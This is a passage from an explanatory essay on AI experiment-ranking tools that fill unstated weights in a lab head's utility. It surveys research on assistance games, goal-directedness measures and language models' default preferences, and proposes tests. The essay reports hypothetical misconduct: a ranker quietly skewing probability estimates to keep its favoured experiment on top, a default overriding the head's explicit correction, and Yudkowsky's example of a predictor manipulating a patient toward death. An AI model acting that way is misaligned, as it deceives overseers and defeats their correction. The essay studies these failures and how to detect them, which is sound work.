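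The assistant also needs a model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models. The models that assumed people build almost perfectly predicted real people's actions poorly. The model they chose combined imitation of the recorded sessions with some planning. With this simulated builder, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only about 3%.

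Human participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and someone removed one extra block, it removed the others.

A laboratory could copy the method more easily than the training data. Laidlaw and colleagues had a collection of complete house plans, so they could always calculate the true score during training. For the animals, the equivalent would be a collection of laboratory heads' complete utility functions, and if that existed, there would be far fewer gaps to fill.

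*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient methods with a mathematical guarantee for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. Both then see the reward. There are far too many pairs of strategies to check one by one, since ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player already give 10^20 pairs.

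Their methods guarantee that the pair earns at least about 63% (exactly 1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, apart from an average shortfall that shrinks as they play. Halving that shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds without prior coordination, and about four times as many if the two players agree on a shared code beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

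The guarantee has conditions that a laboratory may not meet. The assistant must see the reward after every round, so the head would have to report how satisfied they were with each experiment. The head's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning when preferences do respond to earlier rounds. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a head whose opinion of animal studies depends on which ones the ranker has recommended, and a ranker that could shift that opinion raises a separate safety problem.

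*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of much easier games, in which the robot can work out the goal from a single human action. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each will add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side and puts theirs there. A robot that reads actions literally reasons that someone building the other shape would have done this half the time, so the action is only weak evidence. If it started with a 30% probability for the correct shape, it now has 46%, so it still favors the other shape and puts its block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the other shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the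 wrong shape, neither move will correct it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot also draws inferences from the action the person didn't choose. Someone who wanted the other shape could have removed all doubt, without sacrificing anything, by putting a block on top. So a block at the side must mean that both belong there. The robot gets this right whatever its starting beliefs, provided the person chooses actions to be clear. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. But this works only when every goal has a distinct signal that the person can send without sacrificing anything. In the laboratory, turning down a useful study to make a point is a large sacrifice. However, the head has an advantage over the builder, because the head can run the assay no matter what the ranker has concluded.

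All these games assume that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning what they like by trying different options. The paper points out that the usual methods of inferring preferences can fail here, because early choices may be exploration. This setup fits a laboratory head who has never run an animal study and doesn't know how they will feel about one. It fits less well when a preference is unsettled, because there may be no value of θ for either player to discover.

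An AI can also help without inferring preferences. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes assistants that try to increase how much a person's actions influence what happens. The method did better than earlier ones on artificial tests and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In the laboratory, such an assistant might favour the assay because running it leaves the head free to run the study later. It would choose reports for their effects without estimating w, so a ranker can be an assistant without being a value learner.

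### Recording preferences as facts about a speaker

Scientist AI's Predictor is supposed to do only the first of the three things, predicting preferences as facts. This depends largely on how its training data presents what people say. Bengio and colleagues propose rewriting the raw text before training to distinguish claims from facts. Most sentences become records that someone said something, with details such as the source and date. Only direct measurements, completed computations, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth the Predictor must estimate appear as plain statements about the world.

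Suppose the head of the laboratory writes, "We must spare animals wherever possible." The Predictor would receive something like "On 3 March, the head of the laboratory wrote that the laboratory must spare animals wherever possible," rather than an instruction or a truth about animals. The scaffold could then query the Predictor for the probability of a hypothesis like "The head of the laboratory would run the cell assay to spare 40 animals if this meant losing 3.2 points." The Predictor might give this a higher probability if the sentence came from a private note than from a press release. In both cases it would be explaining why a person wrote something, as it might explain a reading on an instrument.

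Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar distinction. A robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't start to want coffee itself. They give the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The robot therefore adopts the aim of satisfying the person, but not the person's desire for coffee. The Predictor isn't supposed to adopt either. Its estimate that the head probably dislikes animal studies should affect its answers to other questions only where it is relevant evidence, just like an estimate that the head is left-handed.

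This separation is only as good as the rewriting step, for which Bengio and colleagues have set out requirements but not yet an algorithm. A signed email is simple to attribute, but a sentence in a laboratory manual such as "Unnecessary animal studies are unacceptable" is harder because it has no obvious speaker and sounds like a statement of fact. The proposed default is to treat such text as a claim, so that any mistake is more likely to be the safer kind.

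The separation also holds only inside the Predictor. To rank the experiments, the scaffold must use the probabilities for w to score outcomes, which makes the head's preference part of a utility function. If the scaffold only sorts the scores, the preference affects only the order. If it compares possible reports by what the head will do after reading them, the whole system is an assistance player, even though the Predictor inside it has answered every question honestly. A reviewer could check the scaffold's code for this comparison, which is easier than looking for it in a neural network.

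The wording of the hypothesis also matters when a preference is unsettled. "The head's weight is above 0.08" may be neither true nor false, but the laboratory can check on Monday whether "the head would choose the assay if someone described both experiments to them on Monday." The answer would still depend on who described the experiments and how, so the scaffold's designers would have to decide which description should count.

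## Judging whether the ranker has a goal

A ranker that only sorts scores isn't a player in an assistance game, but it might still have a goal. Researchers disagree about what makes a system goal-directed, and their definitions give different answers for three versions of the ranker:

- The *fixed* ranker applies the stated utility as written, so animals have a weight of 0.
- The *inferring* ranker works out the weight from the head's past decisions.
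- The *default* ranker asks a language model for the weight and gets 0.1 for every laboratory.

### Breaking a symmetry

Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero call a system goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing, and someone could just as easily have built one that tries to lose. A classifier trained in the usual way doesn't qualify, because the observations alone determine its best answer, but a classifier that gives one class double weight does have a preference.

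A classifier should report a 0.4 probability that the laboratory's compound works. If the programmer doubles the penalty for errors on working compounds, the best report becomes 2 × 0.4 / (2 × 0.4 + 0.6), or 0.57. Doubling the penalty for errors on the other class instead would make it 0.25. No measurement of the compound supports reporting either number rather than 0.4, so the difference comes entirely from which class the programmer chose to penalize more.

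By this standard, even the fixed ranker looks goal-directed. Its utility function gives a working drug 100 points and a failed one −60, and no observation determines those numbers. Fornasiere and colleagues write that their system offers no way for a user to give it a drive to run experiments. An experiment ranker is designed to offer one, because the head supplies a utility function that makes some experiments worth running.

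However, the head broke the symmetry, and the ranker only calculated what follows. The fixed ranker's output is explicitly conditional, showing which experiment is best by the numbers it was given, whereas the double-weighted classifier outputs a preference as though it were a probability.

The original Scientist AI proposal adds the condition that a system pursuing a goal needs a persistent state, to keep track of its arbitrary choice of what to value. The fixed ranker doesn't need one, because it receives its utility with each request. Neither does the inferring ranker, which can estimate the weight from the records again each time. Choosing a weight breaks a symmetry only if the head's preference is unsettled, because then no weight is right and the choice is arbitrary. If the head has an undisclosed preference, the estimate has a right answer, just as the 0.4 does.

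The default ranker comes closest to the double-weighted classifier. The head has said nothing that supports 0.1 over 0.02, and the tendency to answer 0.1 is in the language model's parameters, so it carries over from one laboratory to the next. A programmer who hard-coded a weight of 0 for every laboratory would have made the same kind of choice, since zero is no more neutral than any other number.

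### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the question of what a system prefers with one about prediction. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two predictions of what the system will do. One assumes that it is trying to achieve a particular utility function, and the other assumes that it chooses at random. For a single decision among n options, the formula is:

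```
MEG(U)      = max over β of  average[ log q(d | s) ] − log(1 / n)

q(d | s)    = exp( β × EU(d | s) ) / [ sum over options d' of exp( β × EU(d' | s) ) ]
```

Here s is the situation, d is what the system actually did, and EU is expected utility under U. q gives higher probability to options with higher expected utility, and β sets how much higher. The formula averages over the situations that arise and the system's actual behaviour in them, using the β that gives the best predictions. The name refers to the fact that q includes as few assumptions as possible about the system apart from how well it does on U.

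MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The calculation has three steps:

1. The best β makes q match the mouse's behaviour. This requires exp(2β) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so β is log 2, or about 0.69.
2. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random prediction gives log 0.5 = −0.69.
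3. The difference is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

Suppose a ranker must rank either the cell assay or the animal study first, and the laboratory runs whichever it ranks first. The fixed ranker always picks the option with the higher stated utility, so it scores 0.69 with respect to that utility, the same as the perfect mouse. If the stated utility is complete, the ranker gets the maximum score with respect to the human's utility before anyone has filled a gap.

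To see what gap-filling changes, suppose many laboratories use each version of the ranker. Half of their heads give animals no weight, and the other half count each animal as 0.2 points. Among both groups, half of the laboratories could run the study with 20 animals instead of 40, at the same cost and with the same reliability. Every ranker receives records that reveal the head's weight, but only the inferring ranker uses them. The formula then gives these scores:

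| | Goal: weight of 0 for everyone | Goal: weight of 0.1 for everyone | Goal: each head's own weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranker | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Inferring ranker | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Default ranker | 0 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Each ranker scores the maximum for one goal and close to zero for the other two. By this measure, gap-filling changes which goal the ranker has, and all three versions are equally goal-directed. The inferring ranker scores 0 for any fixed weight because it ranks the study first for half the heads at both study sizes.

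The scores in the last column depend on what information each ranker had. Without the records, the default ranker would have scored 0.69 for the heads' own weights too. The average weight is 0.1, so no ranker could have done better for those heads without information identifying them. The default ranker falls short for them only because it had the records and didn't use them.

#### What the measure leaves out

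MEG is zero when a system can't affect the outcome, so a ranker whose list nobody reads has no goal by this measure, however it calculates the list. But MEG doesn't depend on the strength of the effect. If the heads ran the first experiment on the list only 60% of the time and the other one the rest of the time, every score in the table would stay the same, because a larger β compensates for the weaker influence. MEG therefore doesn't capture Karnofsky's distinction between reporting an answer and carrying it out once the report has any effect on what people do.

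MEG also gives a high score to a system that reliably does the worst thing, because its behaviour is just as predictable. If the heads always ran the second experiment on the list, the fixed ranker would still score 0.69, even though each list led to the worse experiment by the ranker's own utility. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be negative in such cases, but they leave out the sign for simplicity.

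A more serious limitation is that a high score can be a coincidence of the situations tested. A program that lists experiments alphabetically always puts "animal study" before "cell assay", so it would match the fixed ranker's scores exactly. If the study's cost rose from 15 to 20 in half of the laboratories, the fixed ranker would switch to the assay there and keep its score of 0.69, while the alphabetical program's score would fall to 0.04.

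MacDermott and colleagues observed a related effect in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the agent's MEG for reaching it fell, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. They recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goals. Any program that always gives the same answer to the same input has the maximum MEG with respect to its own output, so measuring a ranker by the text it prints would be pointless.

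### Whether the answer depends on the observer

The need to choose variables has led some researchers to conclude that there is no observer-independent fact about goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, begin with four common conditions for agency, then argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a prior choice, which they call a reference frame. All four choices arise in the laboratory:

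- *The system's boundary.* It could include only the sorting program, or also the language model that supplies the weight, or even the head who runs the experiments.
- *The source of its actions.* Depending on which causes an observer includes, the order of the list comes from the program or from the head's request.
- *Its goal.* An observer can describe almost anything as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill.
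- *Its ability to adapt.* The fixed ranker gives different laboratories different lists, which looks like adapting, but it always applies the same rule.

Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of reference frames to future work.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make more specific objections to MEG. A mouse that runs towards cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in the maze fits all three. The ranker's goal could similarly be to have the laboratory run the study, to make good decisions about drugs, or to satisfy the head. This ambiguity is hard to avoid, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate step, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome.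 Since the ranker affects drugs only through the choice of experiment, it will always appear at least as goal-directed towards that choice as towards any outcome involving drugs.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that each respond to the other's moves. The calculation then has to include each mouse's beliefs about the other and quickly becomes intractable. Something similar happens if the head tries to guess why the ranker chose an order while the ranker predicts how the head will react. Looking inside the system doesn't fully solve the problem, because a researcher searching for an internal sign of a goal must still decide what counts as one goal rather than another.

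#### The chess-move objection

LawZero's chess example raises the same difficulty. Suppose someone trains a neural network to label chess moves by quality. It predicts labels from data, so it is a classifier and has no goal under the symmetry-breaking criterion. If a programmer then adds an instruction to play the move with the best label, the result is a chess player, which has a goal. The programmer has changed only how the network's outputs are used. Programmers have built strong chess programs in this way, from networks that learned to predict how good each move is.

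The experiment ranker fits the objection well. A list with "animal study, 15.4" at the top is a set of labels while the head reads it, but it becomes a decision once someone connects it to the laboratory's ordering system. If the head approves whatever comes first, the effect can be much the same.

This is a good argument against judging a component without its surroundings, but it doesn't show that all labels are alike. A label for a chess move can depend only on the position, or it can depend on what the person reading it will do. A test could reveal this difference in a ranker, whatever its outputs are called, by changing only the description of how the head reads the list and checking whether the ranking changes. Any two observers who agreed on the system's boundary would get the same result, just as two observers who agree on a frame of reference measure the same speed for a car.

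### Whose goal it is

If the fixed ranker already scores as goal-directed, the more useful question is whose goal it has. Those who think gap-filling is harmless can argue that the goal belongs to the head the ranker works for. An interpreter who has to guess the meaning of a mumbled word is still speaking for someone else, and the inferring ranker is likewise filling gaps for a head. A goal of its own should stay the same from one head to the next, but the ranker uses 0.2 for one head and 0 for another, and it drops either number when a head corrects it.

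Their opponents can reply that the comparison fails when the speaker hasn't said anything. If a head has never weighed animals against reliability, the weight the ranker supplies can decide which experiment comes first, and in that case the ranker has made the choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026) argue this about financial decisions in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Nobody can specify their preferences for every decision a model might face, so if the model's default attitude differs from the principal's, its choices serve its own objective instead of the principal's. The head could still revise the number, but only after noticing it. And a popular language model that always answered 0.1 would push thousands of laboratories in the same direction, though none of their heads had chosen it.

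Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different rankers. The inferring ranker takes its goal from the head, as long as the head has a preference for it to find. The default ranker doesn't, and neither does the inferring ranker when the preference is unsettled. But choosing a weight is much less than pursuing a goal. A coin toss could also settle the weight of animals, but it wouldn't lead to further steps to protect them. A ranker that pursued its default would do more than use the number 0.1. It might also bias its estimates of the study's reliability, or leave animal studies off the list. We would need experiments to find out whether language models do this.

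### How far language models pursue the goals they are given

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve an assigned goal. This separates a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't make full use of what it can do. Their formula is:

```
GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)
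```

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In the original example, where the study uses 40 animals and the two weights are equally likely, choosing an experiment at random would average 11.8 points. A ranker that can ask the head and gets a reliable answer could average 13.8, ignoring any penalty for asking. If it never asks and puts the assay first, it averages 12.2 and scores (12.2 − 11.8) / (13.8 − 11.8), or 0.2. The fixed ranker averages 11.4 and scores −0.2. On this measure, careful gap-filling makes a ranker more goal-directed, because it serves the head's purposes more fully.

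Everitt and colleagues gave eight models tasks with simulated blocks, such as building the tallest tower from two of them. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error. The researchers also tested the skills needed for the tasks separately, for example by asking only for a block's height, and used the results to simulate what each model could achieve if it fully applied those skills. They ran each task 30 times with each of three different numbers of blocks.

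Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements when finding the heights was only the first step of a larger task, but measured more carefully when it was the whole task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Still, a ranker could fail in the same way by proposing a decision before it has gathered enough evidence.

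A model can also pursue things that its instructions give it no reason to pursue. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B could move through grid mazes to a goal square. The model's accuracy fell as the mazes became larger and more complicated, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

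The researchers then blocked the way with a locked door, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Another maze had two equally short paths to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

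The model may have moved towards keys because they are usually useful in games. It ignored the key in most runs of the simpler maze, so it would be a stretch to call this a hidden goal. But an experiment ranker might have similar habits, such as favouring the kind of experiment that most published papers report. Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze and some of the model's planned moves. The model's moves broadly matched this internal map, which is better evidence of planning than its behaviour alone.

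Models can settle on a goal very quickly when nobody assigns one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) studied models that chose their own goals. In one experiment with made-up words, GPT-5 repeated its goal 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96%, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What language models prefer when the trade-off is open

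The closest real case to the default ranker comes from emergency medicine. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied models that decide whether a patient should go to an emergency department. The missing weight is how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone unnecessarily. Anyone who minimizes expected costs should refer a patient when:

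```
P(emergency) > cost of unnecessary referral / (cost of unnecessary referral + cost of missed emergency)
```

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer anyone whose chance of having an emergency is above 1 in 11. The same formula gives the laboratory's break-even point for developing the compound, 60 / (60 + 100) = 0.375.

Yamin and colleagues inferred the missing weight from the models' behaviour. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning, on 1,248 versions of cases written by doctors. They asked for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation in a separate one. They then calculated which cost ratio best explained the recommendations, given the model's own probabilities. They repeated the decisions with seven stated ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1.

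Yamin and colleagues conclude that "A model's default behavior is not neutral." Without a stated ratio, the models' implied priorities ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of safety. These priorities also shifted with the level of reasoning, so a hospital could change its trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary visits just by adjusting that setting.

Stating the ratio usually worked. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely when they reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction, but less far than instructed. When given a ratio of five or ten, GPT-5-mini caught a roughly 50% higher share of clear emergencies than ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly built on it, with no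 increase in unnecessary referrals. The researchers couldn't reproduce the service exactly, so some of that difference may have other causes.

This is good evidence that a default can act like a weight nobody chose, and that people can often replace it by stating their own. It doesn't show that the models were pursuing the default. The cost ratio summarises behaviour, and calculating it requires assuming that the model acts on the probabilities it reports. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which uses a similar method to separate mistaken beliefs from mismatched preferences, likewise notes that it describes what models do, not the mechanisms that produce that behaviour.

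#### Attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on choices between two investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. They told the models nothing about how much risk to accept. They fitted each model's choices to this formula, in which β now measures dislike of risk:

```
value = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)
```

Every model was averse to risk, but β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114, almost a fourfold difference. By the fitted formula, a model with β below about 0.0057 would prefer a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% to a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a model with a higher β would prefer the safer investment. The models with the lowest and highest β fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so an investor who didn't specify how much risk to accept would get a different portfolio depending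 on which model they asked.

The models' preferences were only partly orderly. The models always favoured an investment that was better in both respects, and their preferences were seldom circular. But when the two options were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding a third option that was plainly worse also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster found that this mattered mainly when a model was nearly indifferent, which is also when a small change in an animal's weight would matter. They also trained one model to match two chosen levels of risk aversion, and it matched both closely. A laboratory that knew what weight it wanted could therefore set a default deliberately.

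#### From stated preferences to behaviour

A consistent preference may have little influence outside the questions that revealed it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models' choices in four areas. The functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices overall and 93.7% of those about animals. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour in experiments. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that preferences fitted to models' answers didn't always predict the models' choices in games. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own monetary payoff.

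*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes from earlier work that models have structured priorities when values conflict, but that these priorities depend on the method used to elicit them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that priorities also differ between companies' models. On requests where developers' written rules gave ambiguous guidance, Claude models consistently put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emphasized emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

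These findings support the worry about who chooses w more than the worry about hidden aims. A ranker's default weight could easily be systematic enough to reverse a close ranking, and two laboratories with the same values could get different answers because they bought different models. But a weight that changes with the wording of the question and doesn't carry over to other behaviour is unlikely to be something the system is working towards.

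### Checks for a built ranker

A laboratory can find out where its ranker's goal comes from without settling the philosophical question, by changing one input at a time and seeing what happens to the list.

#### Replace the stated utility with its opposite

If the goal comes from the head, a ranker given the opposite utility should serve that one just as well. The tester has to calculate the expected ranking first, because opposite utilities can produce the same ranking. Suppose developing a working drug now loses 100 points and developing a failed one gains 60. The laboratory should now drop the compound after a positive result and develop it after a negative one. But the values of information are still 17.2 and 30.4, because a reliable test is just as useful to someone with the opposite aim. If the costs stay the same, the study still leads by 15.4 to 12.2. The ranker's advice about what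 to do after each result should therefore reverse, but a tester who expected the ranking to reverse too would wrongly conclude that the ranker was ignoring its instructions.

Reversing the weight on animals tests the gap more directly. If the utility adds 0.2 points for each animal used, the study's net value rises to 23.4. A ranker that still puts the assay first has a bias against animal studies that isn't in the stated utility. The bias could come from a safety rule the designers added, in which case they should be able to point to it.

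#### Change the principal

The tester can keep the compound and the experiments the same, but replace the records of a head who gives animals no weight with those of one who counts each animal as 0.2 points. A weight borrowed from the head should change from 0 to 0.2. If it stays at 0.1, it is the ranker's own. The weight might also change only partly, say from 0.05 to 0.15, just as the Claude models adjusted only partly to stated cost ratios. This would mean that the ranker is combining the evidence with a default, and the size of the change would show roughly how much each contributes. Weak or contradictory records would justify a partial change, so the test works best with records that make the head's weight clear.

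#### Remove the evidence about the weight

A ranker that infers the weight from the records should become less certain when they are removed. It might report the threshold of 0.08, ask a question, or give a wide range. If it uses 0.1 without comment, then 0.1 is its default. If it keeps using the last head's weight, it has stored that weight, and the next laboratory may get a ranking based on that head's values.

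#### Change only the weights and compare the probabilities

How much an animal matters has no bearing on whether the compound works or how often the study gives a false positive. If the head changes w from 0 to 0.1, the ranker's estimates of 0.4 and 0.9 should stay the same. This check can catch a ranker that keeps an experiment on top by changing its estimates. At a weight of 0.1, the study scores 11.4 and ranks below the assay. But if the ranker also raised its estimate of the study's specificity from 0.90 to 0.93, the study would score 12.5 and return to the top, even though each number would look reasonable by itself.

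Some movement could be random, so the tester should repeat the question several times at each weight and look for a shift that consistently favours one experiment. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities without mentioning costs. This was the right way to measure a default, but it couldn't reveal this problem. A tester would need to ask for the probabilities again after stating each set of costs.

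The ranker might also keep reporting the same probabilities while acting on different ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test for this. Once an observer knows the reported probability, the model's action should provide no further information about the truth. Suppose a ranker reports a 0.4 probability of success for each of 100 compounds with the same payoffs, but recommends developing only half of them. If the recommended half succeed more often, the ranker was using information that its reported probabilities left out.

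Decisions should follow the new weights even though the probabilities don't. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presented the same decision problems as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. The most capable model came closest to the threshold that the instructions implied. If new weights change neither a ranker's probabilities nor its order, it probably can't follow the instruction, and the tester should try a more capable model before suspecting a hidden preference.

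#### Repeat across sessions

The persistent state in LawZero's account should show up over time, so a tester can run the same request in fresh sessions and again after weeks of other work. If the weight the ranker fills in varies randomly between fresh sessions, the ranker has no stable preference, but its rankings are also unreliable. If the weight is always 0.1, the default is stable and probably comes from the language model's parameters.

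A weight that drifts within a long session is a separate case. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes shifts caused by someone trying to persuade the model from those that happen while it reads or does research. A ranker that has just read 50 papers on animal welfare might move the weight from 0.05 to 0.1 and reverse its ranking, even though the head's view hasn't changed.

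The test is most informative when it includes a correction. The head tells the ranker to use 0.02, and the tester checks whether it still does so a month later. A return to 0.1 might only mean that the program didn't save the correction, so the tester should confirm that the instruction is still in the ranker's input. If the ranker uses 0.1 despite having the instruction, the default has overridden the head's explicit choice, and calling the goal borrowed is no longer accurate.

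## Deciding which safety claims survive

A ranker could pass all of these checks and still be unsafe to rely on. The phrase "it is only a tool" combines four claims, and filling a gap can undermine one of them without affecting the others:

- The ranker does not act.
- People can inspect and correct its reasons.
- It has no incentive to influence people.
- Its mistakes stay small.

### Whether the ranker acts

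Filling a gap in the utility doesn't by itself make a ranker act. The program prints a list whether the weight per animal is 0 or 0.1, and the head of the laboratory decides what to run. The one exception among the procedures is a ranker that interrupts the head with a question because it calculates that the answer would be worth their time.

Gap-filling does make it easier to leave the laboratory head out of the decision. If the AI reports only that the study ranks first below a weight of 0.08 points per animal and the assay ranks first above it, somebody still has to choose the weight before an experiment can start. Once a language model supplies a weight of 0.1, the assay ranks first, and a programmer can connect the ranking to the laboratory's ordering system.

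In 2011 Karnofsky thought people would have little reason to make such connections, and in Karnofsky and Tallinn he remarks that hooking a car up to Google Maps is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn later suggested that groups with competing systems would be under pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed, but didn't think it mattered much. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that much software already acts without consulting people. A car applies stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because human advice would be too slow to be useful. A laboratory that ranks hundreds of small experiments a week might also decide that human advice is too slow.

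The claim that the ranker doesn't act therefore depends less on how it fills gaps than on whether the laboratory has a person review the list before running an experiment. Reporting a threshold helps because the process stops until someone answers.

### Whether people can inspect and correct its reasons

Yudkowsky's main objection in 2012 was that Karnofsky's design had four essential components and that nobody had explained how any of them would work:

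- understanding what the user wants
- predicting the consequences of actions
- finding good actions without checking every possible one
- explaining the result to the user

Karnofsky's 2011 sketch of the program covers the first of these with a single function that turns the user's words into a utility. Yudkowsky considered writing that function one of the hard problems of AI safety, and thought a tool needed it as much as an agent did.

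He also doubted that explanations would be easy. If someone asks a chess program why it recommends a move, the complete answer is a search tree with billions of positions. A designer might require explanations that people can understand, but the program then needs a way to score them, and it will pick those with the best effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show what could go wrong if the score rewards accurate predictions. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, so the prediction was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. If the score rewards good outcomes instead, the program may give people false information that leads them to do what it rates as good.

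This objection applies to programs that search for the most effective explanation, not to a ranker that fills in a fixed template with the same rows for every experiment. But someone still has to choose the rows. In a later comment, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If a program has no information that she values the music, it may not mention the difference, and it can't mention every consequence because it would never finish. A good summary therefore requires the same information about the user's values as a good ranking. If the ranker gives animals a weight of zero and uses its utility function to decide which effects to mention, it will leave animals out of both the ranking and the summary.

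#### Karnofsky's reply, tested on the laboratory

Karnofsky had already replied to Tallinn in 2011 that a user who dislikes the result can revise the request. In the 2012 discussion he added that Google Maps doesn't reason as people do either, but its map lets them understand its predictions. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and that working out why it recommended a film would be much harder.

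Karnofsky's reply works well when the result looks wrong to the user. Suppose the head of the laboratory gives animals no weight, and the ranker shows them only "assay first". Three very different rankers could have printed this:

| What the ranker used | Cell assay | Animal study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points per animal | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| 2 points per month of delay instead of 1 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| A specificity of 0.8 for the study instead of 0.9 | 12.2 | 11.8 |

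The head can't tell which of these happened, and even the net values don't distinguish the first two rankers. The head also has no reason to investigate, since a cell assay is a sensible recommendation. Nobody asks for a revision, and the laboratory loses 3.2 points by the head's own standards.

A literal ranker would at least have put the words "animal study" at the top, which might have reminded the head of what was left out. Filling the gap removes that reminder, but adding one sentence to the ranking would restore it: "The order assumes 0.1 points per animal, which you did not specify, and reverses below 0.08." The head can then correct the weight in seconds.

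How much of this claim holds depends on the procedure. A threshold report shows the head exactly what the order depends on. Averaging and inference from the stated utility also produce a weight that the ranker can print, but the head needs to see the range and the evidence as well. A tournament like Co-Scientist's gives the head no number to correct, and Co-Scientist's safety filter can remove an experiment before the head sees it.

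### Whether the ranker has an incentive to influence people

A program that only scores and sorts has no instruction to mislead anyone, but a trained system might have learned to. In 2011, Tallinn suggested that a question-answering system could have an implicit goal, such as maximizing the probability that its answers are true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer on Brazil's team who has to predict how the World Cup will go. One way for the player to be right is to predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly.

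Scientist AI is meant to remove this incentive in three ways. Each question has one correct probability, training never rewards the effects of an answer, and explicit code makes any remaining choices.

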